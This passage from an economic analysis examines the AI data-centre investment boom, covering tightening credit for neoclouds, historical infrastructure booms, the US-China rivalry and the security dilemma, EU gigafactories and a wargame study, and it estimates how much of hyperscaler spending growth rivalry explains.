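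Early in the year, CoreWeave could borrow at 9.75%, but by October investors wanted more than 15% to buy its bonds. At that rate, every $10bn of new borrowing would cost it at least $525m more a year in interest, which already took about a quarter of its revenue.

Investors can also buy insurance against a company failing to repay its debt. In mid-October, Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* reported that insuring $100 of debt for a year cost $2.88 for Oracle, $4.24 for SoftBank and more than $10 for CoreWeave. The Business Times reports that investors put CoreWeave's chance of default above 60%. Such estimates depend on how much lenders would recover. If they got back 40% after a default, a price of $10 would imply a 57% chance over five years:

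1 − e^(−0.10 × 5/0.60) = 0.57

The true chance may be lower, because sellers of insurance also charge for taking on the risk.

#### Construction delays become credit problems

Oracle borrowed $38bn for data centres in Texas and Wisconsin, and planned to use profits from the Wisconsin site to help repay the Texas loan. But state regulators delayed their decision on a power connection, and the Wisconsin site may not open before 2029, a year before the debt comes due. The Business Times found some of this debt trading at 90 cents on the dollar or less. Some of the debt for another delayed Oracle project, in New Mexico, sold for about 80 cents.

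Delays worry lenders partly because tenants may be able to leave if a data centre is late. Bloomberg's *Wall Street’s AI Debt Machine Is Starting to Choke on Supply* describes a hedge fund that refused to finance a data centre because the centre's customer could cancel after a three-month delay. Bloomberg spoke to more than 30 people involved in financing data centres, and all agreed that raising money had become much harder within a few months.

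Parekh reports that new AI debt worldwide fell from $113bn in June to $23bn in September. A few very large deals can distort monthly figures, but banks had also become more cautious by November. Nasdaq 100 companies lost $2.5 trillion of market value on 5 November. Four days later, Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026) reported that some banks were reluctant to finance more AI projects, even with guarantees from leading technology companies, although they had been competing for such deals weeks earlier.

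#### Who can still borrow

Some companies can still borrow. SGGP's *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các khoản vay* reports that Nebius, another neocloud, failed to sell bonds in September but obtained a $3.5bn loan from Citigroup in October by offering collateral. The Business Times found that Meta and Alphabet were paying only modestly higher interest on new debt. But even a strong tenant may not protect its landlord from higher borrowing costs. Xataka reports that debt for a data centre the operator QTS built for Microsoft has become more expensive since April, while the cost of Microsoft's own debt has hardly changed.

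This pattern suggests that credit limits neoclouds more than hyperscalers. Hyperscalers were still sharply increasing their capital spending in the third quarter, although much of it probably came from orders they placed before credit tightened. If neoclouds build less, hyperscalers will have less capacity to rent from them and may have to build more of their own. Owners of existing data centres could also charge more. John Lloyd, a credit investor quoted by The Business Times, argues that slower financing makes finished projects more valuable.

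Heavy borrowing can make credit more expensive. Hindustan Times lists AI debt among the causes of rising interest rates, alongside war in the Gulf, inflation and government borrowing. This is consistent with Caballero's model, in which interest rates rise during the boom and fall only after the economy has built enough capital.

### What railways and telecoms booms left behind

A boom can ruin its investors and still benefit society, as in Turner's "useful bubble". For example, a railway might cost $100m to build and earn $6m a year after running costs. Investors who require a 10% return will value it at only $60m. If its owners go bankrupt and sell it for that price, they and their lenders lose $40m, but the trains can keep running. If passengers and farmers also gain $5m a year beyond what they pay in fares, that is worth another $50m at the same rate. The total benefits are then $110m,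 and society is $10m better off. If users gained only $2m a year, the total would be $80m and society would have lost $20m.

The telecoms boom also left useful assets behind. When many companies failed in the early 2000s, their investors took losses and new owners bought fibre-optic cables at a fraction of the original cost. The new owners used the cables to carry growing internet traffic.

But a crash can also harm people who never invested. Aldasoro and colleagues compared earlier booms in mining, oil, property and information technology, and found that economic growth fell by more than one percentage point on average after the booms ended. The largest fall followed the dot-com boom. The researchers found little evidence of faster growth over the next five years, though that may be too short to judge infrastructure that lasts for decades.

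Equipment makes up about three quarters of the cost of a data centre, according to one rule of thumb, and the building the rest. Most of the money therefore goes on assets that must pay for themselves quickly. At a 10% return, $100m of chips that last five years must provide about $26m of benefits a year to justify their cost, compared with $10m a year for $100m of railway that lasts indefinitely.

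## National rivalry: a contest to win, or one that governments and firms create

A government that fears depending on others for AI may want chips that will never repay their cost, and this demand can add to what companies would build for profit. Some people who accept this see the rivalry behind it as a real contest for power that democracies must win, while others think governments and companies partly create the contest by insisting that everyone is already in one.

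### The case for building more in democracies

In *The Compute Coalition*, a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that the countries hosting AI data centres will help decide who controls the technology and how people use it. An army that runs its AI on foreign servers could lose access in a crisis. A government can tax, inspect and regulate a data centre on its own soil more easily than one abroad. If AI shifts income from wages to company profits, countries with no data centres could lose tax revenue and gain nothing in return. A country with even a small share of the world's capacity could gain bargaining power, much as OPEC members do from oil, if it could credibly threaten to switch that capacity off.

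Phillips-Robins and colleagues also think it matters which kind of government leads. Authoritarian rulers have always depended on workers and soldiers who might turn against them, and AI could reduce that dependence while making surveillance cheaper. They expect secrecy and a reluctance to report bad news, which contributed to disasters such as Chernobyl, to make AI accidents more likely too. A close race would push democracies to cut corners on safety, so in their view a clear democratic lead would make AI safer.

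The United States hosted about three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, and China hosted 14%. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the American lead fragile, because data centre builders in the United States face power shortages and growing local opposition. They also warn against relying too much on the Gulf states, which have close ties to China and are within range of Iran. Iranian forces struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose a loose coalition of democracies in which, for example, Canada might supply hydroelectric power and European investors might provide some of the money.

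Their own figures make the American lead look more secure than they suggest. They estimate China's production of AI chips at 1–4% of the American level in 2025 and expect 1–2% in 2026. China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States in 2024, so it has plenty of power but few chips to use it on. The lead could still shrink quickly if China learned to make advanced chips in quantity, or if American export controls weakened.

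Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want to change where companies build and don't need the boom as a whole to go faster. But their main proposals, quicker permits and grid connections, would speed up building in every country that adopted them. While chip factories are selling all they can make, faster building would mostly change which countries get the chips. Once chips became easier to get, it would add to the world's total computing capacity.

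### How much speed is worth to a builder

Their advice to governments rests on a financial model of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data centre in each of ten countries. Each site would be about a tenth of the size of today's largest. The model adds up costs, taxes and revenue over 12 years, includes the site's estimated value at the end, and discounts later income by about 6% a year. In the United States, the site is worth roughly $10bn. The table shows how much setbacks would reduce that value.

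| Change | Value lost, $ millions |
|---|---|
| The site opens a year late | 543 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 441 |
| State tax breaks end | 338 |
| The site opens three months late | 178 |
| A 20% tariff on servers, with buyers bearing 60% of it | 172 |

A company should be willing to pay double for electricity if that lets it open a data centre a year earlier. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that governments should shorten queues rather than subsidise power.

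The cost of delay follows almost directly from the discount rate. Pushing a project worth $10bn back by one year at 6% reduces its value by

10 × (1 − 1/1.06) = $0.57bn

which is close to the model's answer. A company that required a higher return would lose a larger share of the value with each year of delay. A frontier developer has a further reason to hurry, because an earlier start also lets it begin work on its next model sooner. The model bases revenue on the price of renting chips, so it doesn't measure that advantage.

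Differences in speed largely determine how the ten countries rank. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a project takes 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. These estimates involve a lot of judgement. Partly out of caution, the researchers set the American figure five months above the average for the projects they examined, which is more than twice the gap between the United States and the UAE. An extra year of delay would drop the United States from second place to fifth, and a long war in the Gulf would drop the UAE from first to sixth.

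The model also assumes that a site earns the same revenue in every country. Revenue matters more than anything in the table, since a 5% increase would raise the site's value by 8.5%. Governments can influence where companies build by speeding up permits, but whether a site is profitable depends mainly on customers.

### The case that the race creates itself

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, sees the race with China as a story that serves American firms. Since the mid-2010s, the industry's defenders have used it to argue against a federal data-protection law, a package of antitrust reforms and a bill on AI accountability. More recently, it has also helped justify subsidies and direct investment. If a company's growth is treated as a matter of national security, both regulating the company and letting it fail seem to endanger the country. AI Now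 also says that OpenAI threatened to move its business elsewhere if the American government didn't support it enough.

Nvidia has taken a version of the argument to other countries. It coined the term "sovereign AI" for a nation's ability to produce its own AI, and governments that want this need chips, which Nvidia sells. Their orders would also help protect Nvidia if the hyperscalers cut back.

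This evidence shows that companies benefit from talk of a race and use it when they lobby. It doesn't show how many data centres they built as a result, and a company can exploit a threat that is also real. Talk of a race can also hurt the industry. American export controls, which rest on the same fear of China, have closed off a large market for Nvidia.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson object to the race metaphor. They point out that the space race had a finish line on the Moon, whereas military AI is a continuing build-up in which the leader gains only a temporary advantage. To make that advantage permanent, a country would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research or threaten it into submission. Arbel and Tokson think politicians should say so openly if this is what they mean by winning.

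Arbel and Tokson also argue that the faster America develops advanced AI, the sooner China will have it too, because the leader's discoveries help its rivals catch up. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and kept the method secret. But competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Developers can also train a model on a rival's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says that three Chinese developers used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its models. A more intense race would also lead to spying, and AI companies are easier targets than nuclear laboratories.

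Chips spread much more slowly than ideas. Arbel and Tokson accept that countries have kept a lead for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on chips. Those leads, like a lead in compute, depend on factories, capital and practical know-how. If discoveries spread within months, a country with more chips can apply everyone's discoveries on a larger scale, which is a reason to build more. Arbel and Tokson name chip design, data centres and power generation as plausible routes to a lasting lead. They mainly object to using the race as an excuse not to weigh costs and benefits, as usual, before deciding how to regulate.

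A short lead could also become a long one if AI systems learned to improve themselves. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and limits on hardware and electricity to slow the process, giving rivals time to begin it too. Their argument fails if the first country gains a decisive advantage before the second can start.

Both sides therefore agree that a close race is dangerous. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to avoid that danger by widening their lead, but Arbel and Tokson expect the attempt to make China speed up.

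### Why defensive building can look like a threat

Scholars of international relations call this problem the security dilemma. One state takes measures to defend itself, another reads them as preparation for an attack and responds, and both end up less secure. Compute is especially likely to cause such misunderstandings because the same chips can be used to help a hospital or to plan a cyberattack. Satellite images can show a foreign government how large a data centre is, but not what its owner uses it for.

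Suppose two governments must each decide whether to hold back or build faster. The table gives invented scores for one of them, and the other's scores follow the same pattern.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds faster |
|---|---|---|
| Government holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Government builds faster | 8 | 6 |

Each government does best when both hold back. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better still by building alone. But holding back is risky. If a government thinks there is a probability p that its rival will hold back, its average scores are

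hold back: 10p

build faster: 8p + 6(1 − p)

Holding back is the better choice only if p is above 75%. If p is 80%, holding back scores 8.0 and building scores 7.6. If p is 70%, holding back scores 7.0 and building scores 7.4, so the government builds.

A few speeches about winning an AI race could therefore start one, even if neither government's goals have changed. They only have to make each side a little less confident that the other will hold back. Arbel and Tokson think that race talk has this effect, and that each round of investment then serves as more evidence that the race is real.

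Reassurance doesn't work if one side wants dominance. A rival that would score 12 by building alone will build whatever anyone else does, and a government that holds back to calm it will score 0 instead of 6. Phillips-Robins and colleagues fear something close to this, since they expect China to keep building if democracies slow down. It is hard to tell from outside whether fear or ambition drives the United States and China, because either motive would lead them to build. The clearest test would be for one of them to slow down in a way the other could verify, but neither wants to go first.

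### Public money and private plans

Governments support data centres in different ways, and headline figures often combine planned public spending with the private investment that governments hope for. The table draws on Phillips-Robins and colleagues, AI Now and, for the European Union, El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*. A dash means these sources give no comparable total.

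| Place | Main forms of help | Public money | Announced private plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Quick permits in some states, tax relief | Tax relief worth about $400m to a 100 MW site | $500bn for the Stargate venture |
| China | State funds for the AI supply chain, quick permits | Over $150bn since 2014, plus up to $47.5bn from 2024 | – |
| UAE | State investment funds, priority from state-owned utilities | – | – |
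| European Union | Purchases of computing from selected sites | Up to €10bn | At least €20bn, which officials hope to attract |
| India | A 20-year tax holiday for foreign operators | Over $500m for an eligible 100 MW site | – |

The American government contributes mainly by letting companies build. In Abilene, Texas, Stargate's builders received their first permit for on-site gas turbines within two weeks of applying. The $500bn announced for Stargate in January 2025 was a private plan, so we can't use it to estimate how much the government will spend.

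China's state funds come to about $200bn over more than a decade, roughly a quarter of what the five American hyperscalers are forecast to spend in 2026 alone. China's total spending is higher, because its companies also spend their own money.

The UAE and Saudi Arabia invest abroad as well as at home. An Emirati fund, MGX, is backing a data-centre venture worth more than $30bn in France. The UAE can count this money as state investment and France can count it as foreign investment, so adding up national announcements may include it twice. The €109bn total that France announced in February 2025 consists of investment pledges.

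Some governments provide land or speed up development instead of giving cash. France has identified 12 sites that already have land permits and four more near power stations. The United Kingdom's AI Growth Zones offer discounted electricity and faster planning approval, and the government hopes they will bring grid connections forward by up to five years.

#### Europe's gigafactories

The EU's announced plans for AI data centres are far ahead of actual building. Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU offered €10bn in July towards seven very large AI data centres, to help it catch up with the United States and China. But *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the EU had committed only about €1bn and that the chips would still be American. El Derecho adds that Brussels has signed letters of intent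 with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help bidders obtain hardware. The project may give Europe more control over its data centres, but Europe will still depend on foreign suppliers for the chips, which are the most important part.

The rest of the public money is uncertain. According to Antena 3's *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*, 18 of the EU's 27 governments have pledged about €3bn between them. The other nine have pledged nothing, and the Dutch said they had no room in their budget. Each contributing government must agree to buy computing from its national project and spend at least as much on it as the EU contributes, so without further pledges the EU could add at most another €3bn, for a total of €6bn.

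Companies also have doubts. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* describes fears that few European companies will want to rent computing power to train their own models. The EU requires sites to split their computing equally between training and use, but industry experts estimate that current demand is about 30% for training and 70% for use.

The European Commission says public funds will cover 34% of costs, but the money pays only for AI chips, not for buildings, networks or electricity. Since equipment is about three quarters of a data centre's cost, public funds would cover only about a quarter of the total.

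Nearly two years after the announcement, nobody has started building. The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027. It originally planned for each site to hold about 100,000 AI chips, as many as Stargate Abilene was already running in December 2025.

### Coordinated projects, an uncoordinated total

These projects themselves involve coordination between governments and firms. Spain's bid for a gigafactory comes from a consortium of the national government, the Catalan government, a bank, a construction company, the telephone company Telefónica and an AI firm. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to prioritise AI. In Washington, people from the technology industry hold senior posts that shape AI policy.

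But these partners coordinate only how and where to build. No one is responsible for deciding whether the world is building too much, or for considering the fear that a new site may cause in another country. The total buildout is therefore uncoordinated, even though partners plan many of the individual projects together.

Better coordination among allies could reduce total spending or increase it. In the contest model used earlier, four equal countries competing separately for a prize worth $900bn would spend $675bn between them. If they formed two alliances, and each alliance acted as one competitor, they would spend only $450bn, because allies would no longer be competing with each other. But dividing the world into two alliances could make winning seem more important. If both alliances valued the prize over 50% more as a result, they would spend more than the four separate countries.

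Coordination can also slow construction. The EU's plan needed contributions from many national budgets and has yet to produce a data centre. American companies needed little agreement among governments and have built several of the world's largest data centres.

### Acting out the race

Role-playing games offer another way to study how governments and companies might respond to one another. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. The teams try to develop AI that would change society as profoundly as farming or the steam engine did. Each turn, they choose policies and research projects, some in secret.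 A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling dice.

In the games, companies usually sided with their own governments. Players on the two Chinese teams often sat together and planned their moves jointly without being told to. Every team tried to gather researchers, data and compute. In about a third of the more recent games, China acted against Taiwan mainly to gain compute, which led to an invasion and the seizure of TSMC's chip factories.

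Teams agreed in only a few games to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI together, and usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Some teams did pause development at an earlier stage, and those games tended to end better.

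Other results bear on the dispute about who should lead. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same turn, which fits Arbel and Tokson's doubts that any lead would last. Players representing China's government took safety at least as seriously as those representing America's. This counts against the prediction that authoritarian governments would be more reckless, but most of the players were European or North American and could only guess how China's government would behave.

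The games show ways a race could escalate, but they are poor evidence of how likely each is. The same three people helped design the game, ran the sessions, judged the players' moves and wrote up the results. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied largely on memory for many of the others. They also wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early.

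The players were unusual too. In at least 25 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members are much more concerned about AI risk than most people. Such players may understand the subject well, but they may also have arrived expecting a race.

A game also ends, so a team that breaks an agreement on the last turn doesn't have to keep dealing with the others, as a real government would. A player who orders an attack on a rival's data centre risks only losing the game.

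## How much of the growth is due to rivalry: the evidence

All the explanations for the growth predict heavy spending, so we can't tell from the amount companies spend which one is right. Suppose two cloud companies are each considering a data centre that costs $10bn and would add $11bn to the company's income over its life. The first would earn all of that from new customers, while the second would earn $4bn from new customers and $7bn from existing ones who would otherwise leave for a competitor. Both companies build, and their financial accounts look the same. Without rivals, only the first would have built, because the second would have kept its existing customers anyway.

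Rivalry and demand would produce the same spending data, which economists call an identification problem. A company in a contest and a company meeting demand both invest until the return on the last dollar just covers its cost. Wachter and Wachter infer a 2.7-fold jump in productivity from the spending, so their method would count business taken from rivals as productivity.

Checking whether the investment pays for itself doesn't show how much of it is due to rivalry. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* tests whether AI revenue covers a year's share of the equipment's cost, the running costs and the return investors require. A purely defensive data centre can pass this test, because the company would lose the revenue without it.

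### What each account predicts

Responses to changes in circumstances are better evidence of rivalry's role than levels of spending. The table shows how companies, or governments in the last row, would be expected to respond to four kinds of change.

| Account | A rival expands | Each task needs fewer chips | Credit tightens | Their own chips stand idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | Leaders build more, followers often less | Spending holds up unless the prize shrinks | Indebted companies cut, cash-rich ones carry on | They keep ordering and avoid helping rivals |
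| Demand | They build less, unless the rival has spotted new demand | Spending rises only if demand is elastic | They cut a little | They order less or rent the chips out |
| Credit | They build more if investors rewarded the rival | It depends on how investors take the news | They cut sharply | They keep building until investors object |
| National rivalry | Governments respond to foreign expansion | Governments keep building | Public money fills some gaps | Governments hold the chips in reserve |

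The first entry follows from the fixed-prize contest described earlier, where three equal firms each cut back when the others expand. A firm that outspends all its rivals combined expands when they do. Its best budget is √(VY) − Y, where V is the prize and Y is what its rivals spend. With a prize of $900bn, a firm facing $100bn of rival spending should spend $200bn, and if its rivals add $21bn, it should add $9bn. A smaller company that cuts back when others expand could therefore also be in a contest.

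### "The risk of underinvesting"

On Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024), held in July, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked whether the industry might be overbuilt by 2025. Sundar Pichai replied that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said that Alphabet could use any surplus equipment elsewhere in its business for years, and that failing to invest enough "to be at the front" would have much worse consequences.

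Being at the front means being ahead of someone, so Pichai's remark is some evidence of rivalry. But a company with no rivals might also build more than it expects to need, as an electricity company does when a blackout would cost more than an idle generator. The best amount of capacity leaves this chance of running short:

chance of shortage = cost of an idle unit / (cost of an idle unit + cost of a missing unit)

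Suppose a company's demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 150 units. Each idle unit costs it $1m, and each missing unit loses it $3m of profit. The company should build 125 units, which leaves a 25% chance of shortage. If it has rivals, and customers who leave may never come back, suppose each missing unit costs $9m instead. The company should then build 140 units, which leaves only a 10% chance of shortage. Of the 40 units above average demand, 25 are insurance against ordinary lost sales and 15 are due to rivalry.

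Later events fit the insurance reading. The glut that Sandler asked about did not arrive in 2025, when Microsoft was still short of capacity. Pichai also said on the call that different companies' models were converging towards similar basic abilities, which suggests he did not expect the best model to take the market. But he had reason to justify the spending to investors, and his answer doesn't show how much less Alphabet would have built without rivals.

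Buntz (2026), in *The gunslinger's dilemma*, suggests that executives also spend to protect their own careers. A manager who overspends along with everyone else can claim to have followed the industry, but one who holds back alone and misses the boom has no such excuse. Companies would then follow each other's spending even if their shareholders gained nothing.

### After DeepSeek

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 suggested that developers could build advanced models with far fewer chips. The trade association CCIA thought such advances could force established companies to rethink their investment. The five hyperscalers instead raised their capital spending by 69% that year. Amazon had planned an increase of more than 50%, according to *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), and its spending rose by 59%.

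A contest could explain this, because every developer could copy DeepSeek's methods and none wanted to have fewer chips than its rivals. But cheap imitation also reduces the gain from winning, which should have reduced spending. Demand could explain it if cheaper AI attracted enough new use, or if customers wanted the new reasoning models, which need more computing for each answer. Some of the year's spending also came from orders placed before R1 existed. The episode counts against the simple forecast that better methods would quickly shrink budgets, but it doesn't favour either explanation.

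### Forecasts that nearly tripled

Analysts have badly underestimated how much the hyperscalers would spend. A Barron's analysis carried by Mint found that by August 2026 analysts had raised their spending forecasts for the 2027 financial year by an average of 183%, compared with a usual revision of 33% over the past decade. The increases ranged from 78% for Microsoft to 266% for Alphabet, where the forecast rose from $82bn to $301bn.

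The companies also raised their own spending plans. Fitzgerald shows that between January and July, Amazon's plan for 2026 rose from $200bn to $220bn, and the midpoint of Alphabet's range rose from $180bn to $200bn. The equal $20bn increases could mean that the companies were matching each other, that both saw the same growth in orders, or that both paid the same higher price for memory.

Rivalry is also hard to detect from the order of announcements. A company that reacts to a rival must move second, but the hyperscalers report almost together. In October, Alphabet and Microsoft reported on the 28th and Amazon on the 29th. That week, Pichai described Alphabet's spending as "a long-range planning process" (TechCentral.ie, *Shares in Google owner Alphabet plummet on profit miss, ad slowdown*, 2026), so a response to a rival might take months to appear.

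Rivals' share prices give a better clue. When Alphabet raised the top of its 2026 spending range from $190bn to $205bn in July, its shares fell 7% the next day, and shares in the other hyperscalers fell too. If investors had seen the larger budget mainly as a sign of strong demand, the rivals' shares should have risen. The fall fits a race in which rivals must now spend more or fall behind. It would also fit a general rise in chip prices, which hurts every buyer.

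A wider comparison of listed companies has the same weakness. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures each firm's exposure to AI in September 2025 and follows its capital spending over three quarters ending by June 2026. Firms one standard deviation more exposed spent about 9.6% more, after allowing for their industry, other characteristics and the previous year's spending. But more exposed firms probably have both more customers who want AI and more rivals who sell it, so the comparison can't separate the effect of demand from that of rivalry.

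#### Companies that did not follow

Apple has not increased its spending nearly as much. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds that Apple's shares fell in June 2025, when its AI announcements disappointed investors, but held up better than those of several big spenders when fears of a bubble spread around the end of the year. Rivalry therefore does not force every large technology company to build, although Apple has fewer customers to lose by waiting because it does not run a large cloud business.

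Oracle, which sells cloud computing, expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). If Oracle were simply matching its rivals, it would not announce a fall while they were planning increases. But its debts may leave it little choice, and it wants to stop relying on outside finance by 2029.

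### Renting chips to a rival

xAI rented chips to Anthropic, a competitor, which a company in a contest for a few top positions should hesitate to do. Hindustan Times' *Will Someone Finally Blink in the AI Spending War?* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay xAI $1.25bn a month, or $15bn a year, which is more than the $12.7bn SpaceX spent on AI capital investment in 2025. xAI evidently preferred the income to keeping the chips from a rival, as a company selling into a strong market would.

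The deal did not slow SpaceX down. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the company plans to invest $88.1bn in 2026 and $278bn in 2027. Renting may even encourage such plans, because it makes losing the race less costly.

Meta's spending is less clear evidence of rivalry. Mark Zuckerberg told shareholders in May 2026 that Meta had a use for its own compute, but could sell capacity if it ever felt it had "overbuilt". In July, Bloomberg reported that Meta was developing a cloud business. Renting out capacity would not by itself show that Meta built too much, although Hindustan Times treats it as near-proof. Zuckerberg did not say that Meta had overbuilt, and Amazon builds data centres in order to rent them out. In October, Meta raised the bottom of its 2026 spending range from $130bn to $135bn. Idle chips would suggest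 that Meta was racing its rivals, but it may simply have found a new business to build for.

After the report, an index of semiconductor shares fell 11% in two days, and SK Hynix fell 17%. Investors seem to have thought that one large buyer's spare capacity could mean fewer orders for all chip suppliers.

*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), a scenario analysis, reads both cases as early signs of limit pricing, in which established companies charge enough to cover their running costs but too little for a newcomer to recover the cost of building. If so, renting would be part of the rivalry. Testing this requires comparing the rent per chip with the cost of a new one, and the monthly total in Anthropic's deal doesn't reveal that rent. Low rents would also be a strange choice during a shortage, when newcomers struggle to buy chips anyway.

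### Cash flow and share prices

Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations minus its capital spending. The combined free cash flow of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from $36.4bn in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2bn a year later, according to Finance.ua. Microsoft's stayed positive, at $18.6bn.

These numbers do not show that the money was wasted, or that rivalry caused the spending. Any company that pays this year for equipment it will use for six years can run short of cash while it grows. Some of the outflow was also unrelated to building. Alphabet's minus $9.1bn included a $5.2bn payment for a European fine and the cost of stocking chips for sale, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss, Ad Slowdown* (2026).

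The four companies lost about $900bn of market value after publishing these results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Investors may have been reacting to more than the spending. Alphabet left its 2026 spending plan unchanged, but its shares fell 13% after growth in its search business slowed from 17% to 12%. Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, also reports a weak forecast for Amazon's holiday quarter. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% in late trading after strong growth at Azure.

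Investors fear both that companies are overspending and that a company that spends too little will fall behind its rivals, according to CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens*. A fall in a company's share price could reflect either fear.

Alphabet and Amazon said they would spend considerably more in 2027, even though their cash was running down and credit had tightened for weaker borrowers. This suggests that easy credit is not the main reason the largest companies build. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that it might be more convenient to spread the company's spending over 25 years, but that this was "not the world that we live in". A company with no competitors could make its customers wait, so rivalry may affect how fast the hyperscalers build more than how much they eventually build.

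### When more money buys few more chips

If manufacturers cannot make more chips this year, companies that bid against each other will mostly raise the price. The supply elasticity measures this. It is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is e, multiplying total spending by S multiplies the number of chips by

S^(e/(1 + e))

The table shows what happens when buyers double their spending.

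| Supply elasticity | Rise in price | Rise in quantity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 15% |
| 1 | 41% | 41% |
| 3 | 19% | 68% |

Delivery delays suggest that the short-run elasticity is low. Microsoft spent $45.2bn in the third quarter of 2026, less than the $50bn it had expected. It said that outside suppliers had delivered capacity late and that its overall plans had not changed. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply. A fiercer race could not have made Microsoft build much more that quarter. Further up the supply chain, Intel said shortages of memory, packaging and other components had held back its shipments, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026).

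Rising prices also suggest rivalry among buyers. The investment firm AllianceBernstein warns in *Proof Pending* (2026) that higher costs for processors and memory threaten the return on AI investment. But a newer chip may cost more because it does more, so higher prices alone do not prove that buyers are bidding against each other for the same goods.

Suppliers' profit margins would be better evidence, since scarcity lets a supplier charge more without spending more. Share prices are an indirect guide. Barron's looked at five companies that Evercore ISI, a research firm, considers highly exposed to AI spending. Their shares returned 100% on average in 2026 up to August, while the hyperscalers' shares lost 3.6%. Investors seem to expect suppliers to keep much of the money. But analysts may have been more likely to pick companies that had already done well, and one of the five, CoreWeave, buys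 chips itself.

The price of rented computing is harder to track. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) notes that cloud companies post hourly prices online but often negotiate separate contracts with large customers. A posted price could stay flat while the largest buyers paid much more or much less.

Supply responds more over several years. The record for computing capacity at a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year, which would be impossible if suppliers could not expand. Klein finds that investment further up the supply chain is now rising because chips and memory are scarce. So bidding that mostly raises prices today can fund factories that add capacity later, perhaps after demand has peaked.

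### How companies respond to rivals elsewhere

In other industries, economists have measured how firms respond to rivals' investment. To do this, they need an event that changes one firm's plans without directly affecting the other's. *Local peer effects and corporate investment*, by Bao and Götz, uses increases in American state corporate taxes. A tax rise in one state can lower investment by firms exposed to it, and the paper examines how neighbouring firms responded. It found that firms' investment rose and fell with their neighbours'. Spending on buildings and machines affected neighbours' spending on buildings and machines, but not their spending on intangible assets.

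Frésard and Bustamante (2020), in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?*, found that firms tend to invest more when their competitors do. The effect was stronger in concentrated markets, which suggests it could be strong in cloud computing. But it was also stronger for small firms with poor information, so it may be weaker for large, well-informed firms such as Microsoft and Amazon.

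Both studies point to learning as an explanation. A company that sees a rival expand may conclude that demand is stronger than it thought. Such learning makes companies build more than they would if they ignored one another, even if none is trying to take another's customers. It can make investment more accurate, but if the first company misjudged demand, it spreads the mistake.

### A range for rivalry's share

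Rivalry's effect can be estimated by comparing forecast spending with what the same five hyperscalers would spend in 2026 if they had the same customers and lenders but ignored each other's plans and did not fear losing their positions. They are actually forecast to spend $755bn, which is $600bn more than in 2022. The evidence is consistent with rivalry explaining between a tenth and a half of that increase, or $60–300bn. This range is a judgement, and no one has measured the effect.

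Rivalry probably accounts for some of the growth. Pichai gave competitive position as a reason to build, Alphabet's larger budget lowered its rivals' share prices, and firms in other industries respond to one another. The share of growth due to rivalry is probably not much more than half, because customers have been filling new capacity, cloud profits have grown quickly, and xAI found that chips could earn good money even when it wasn't using them to compete. Applied to 2026, the BIS's conservative estimate in *The AI investment race* would make about $250bn of the spending excessive, which is towards the top of the range from zero to half. But that estimate is based on the assumption that firms are racing, and it measures excess against the benefit to society.

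Rivalry probably accounts for a smaller share of computing capacity than of spending. If it accounts for $200bn of spending, total spending is 36% higher than it would otherwise be. Capacity would then be only 6% higher if the elasticity of supply is 0.25, or 26% higher if it is 3.

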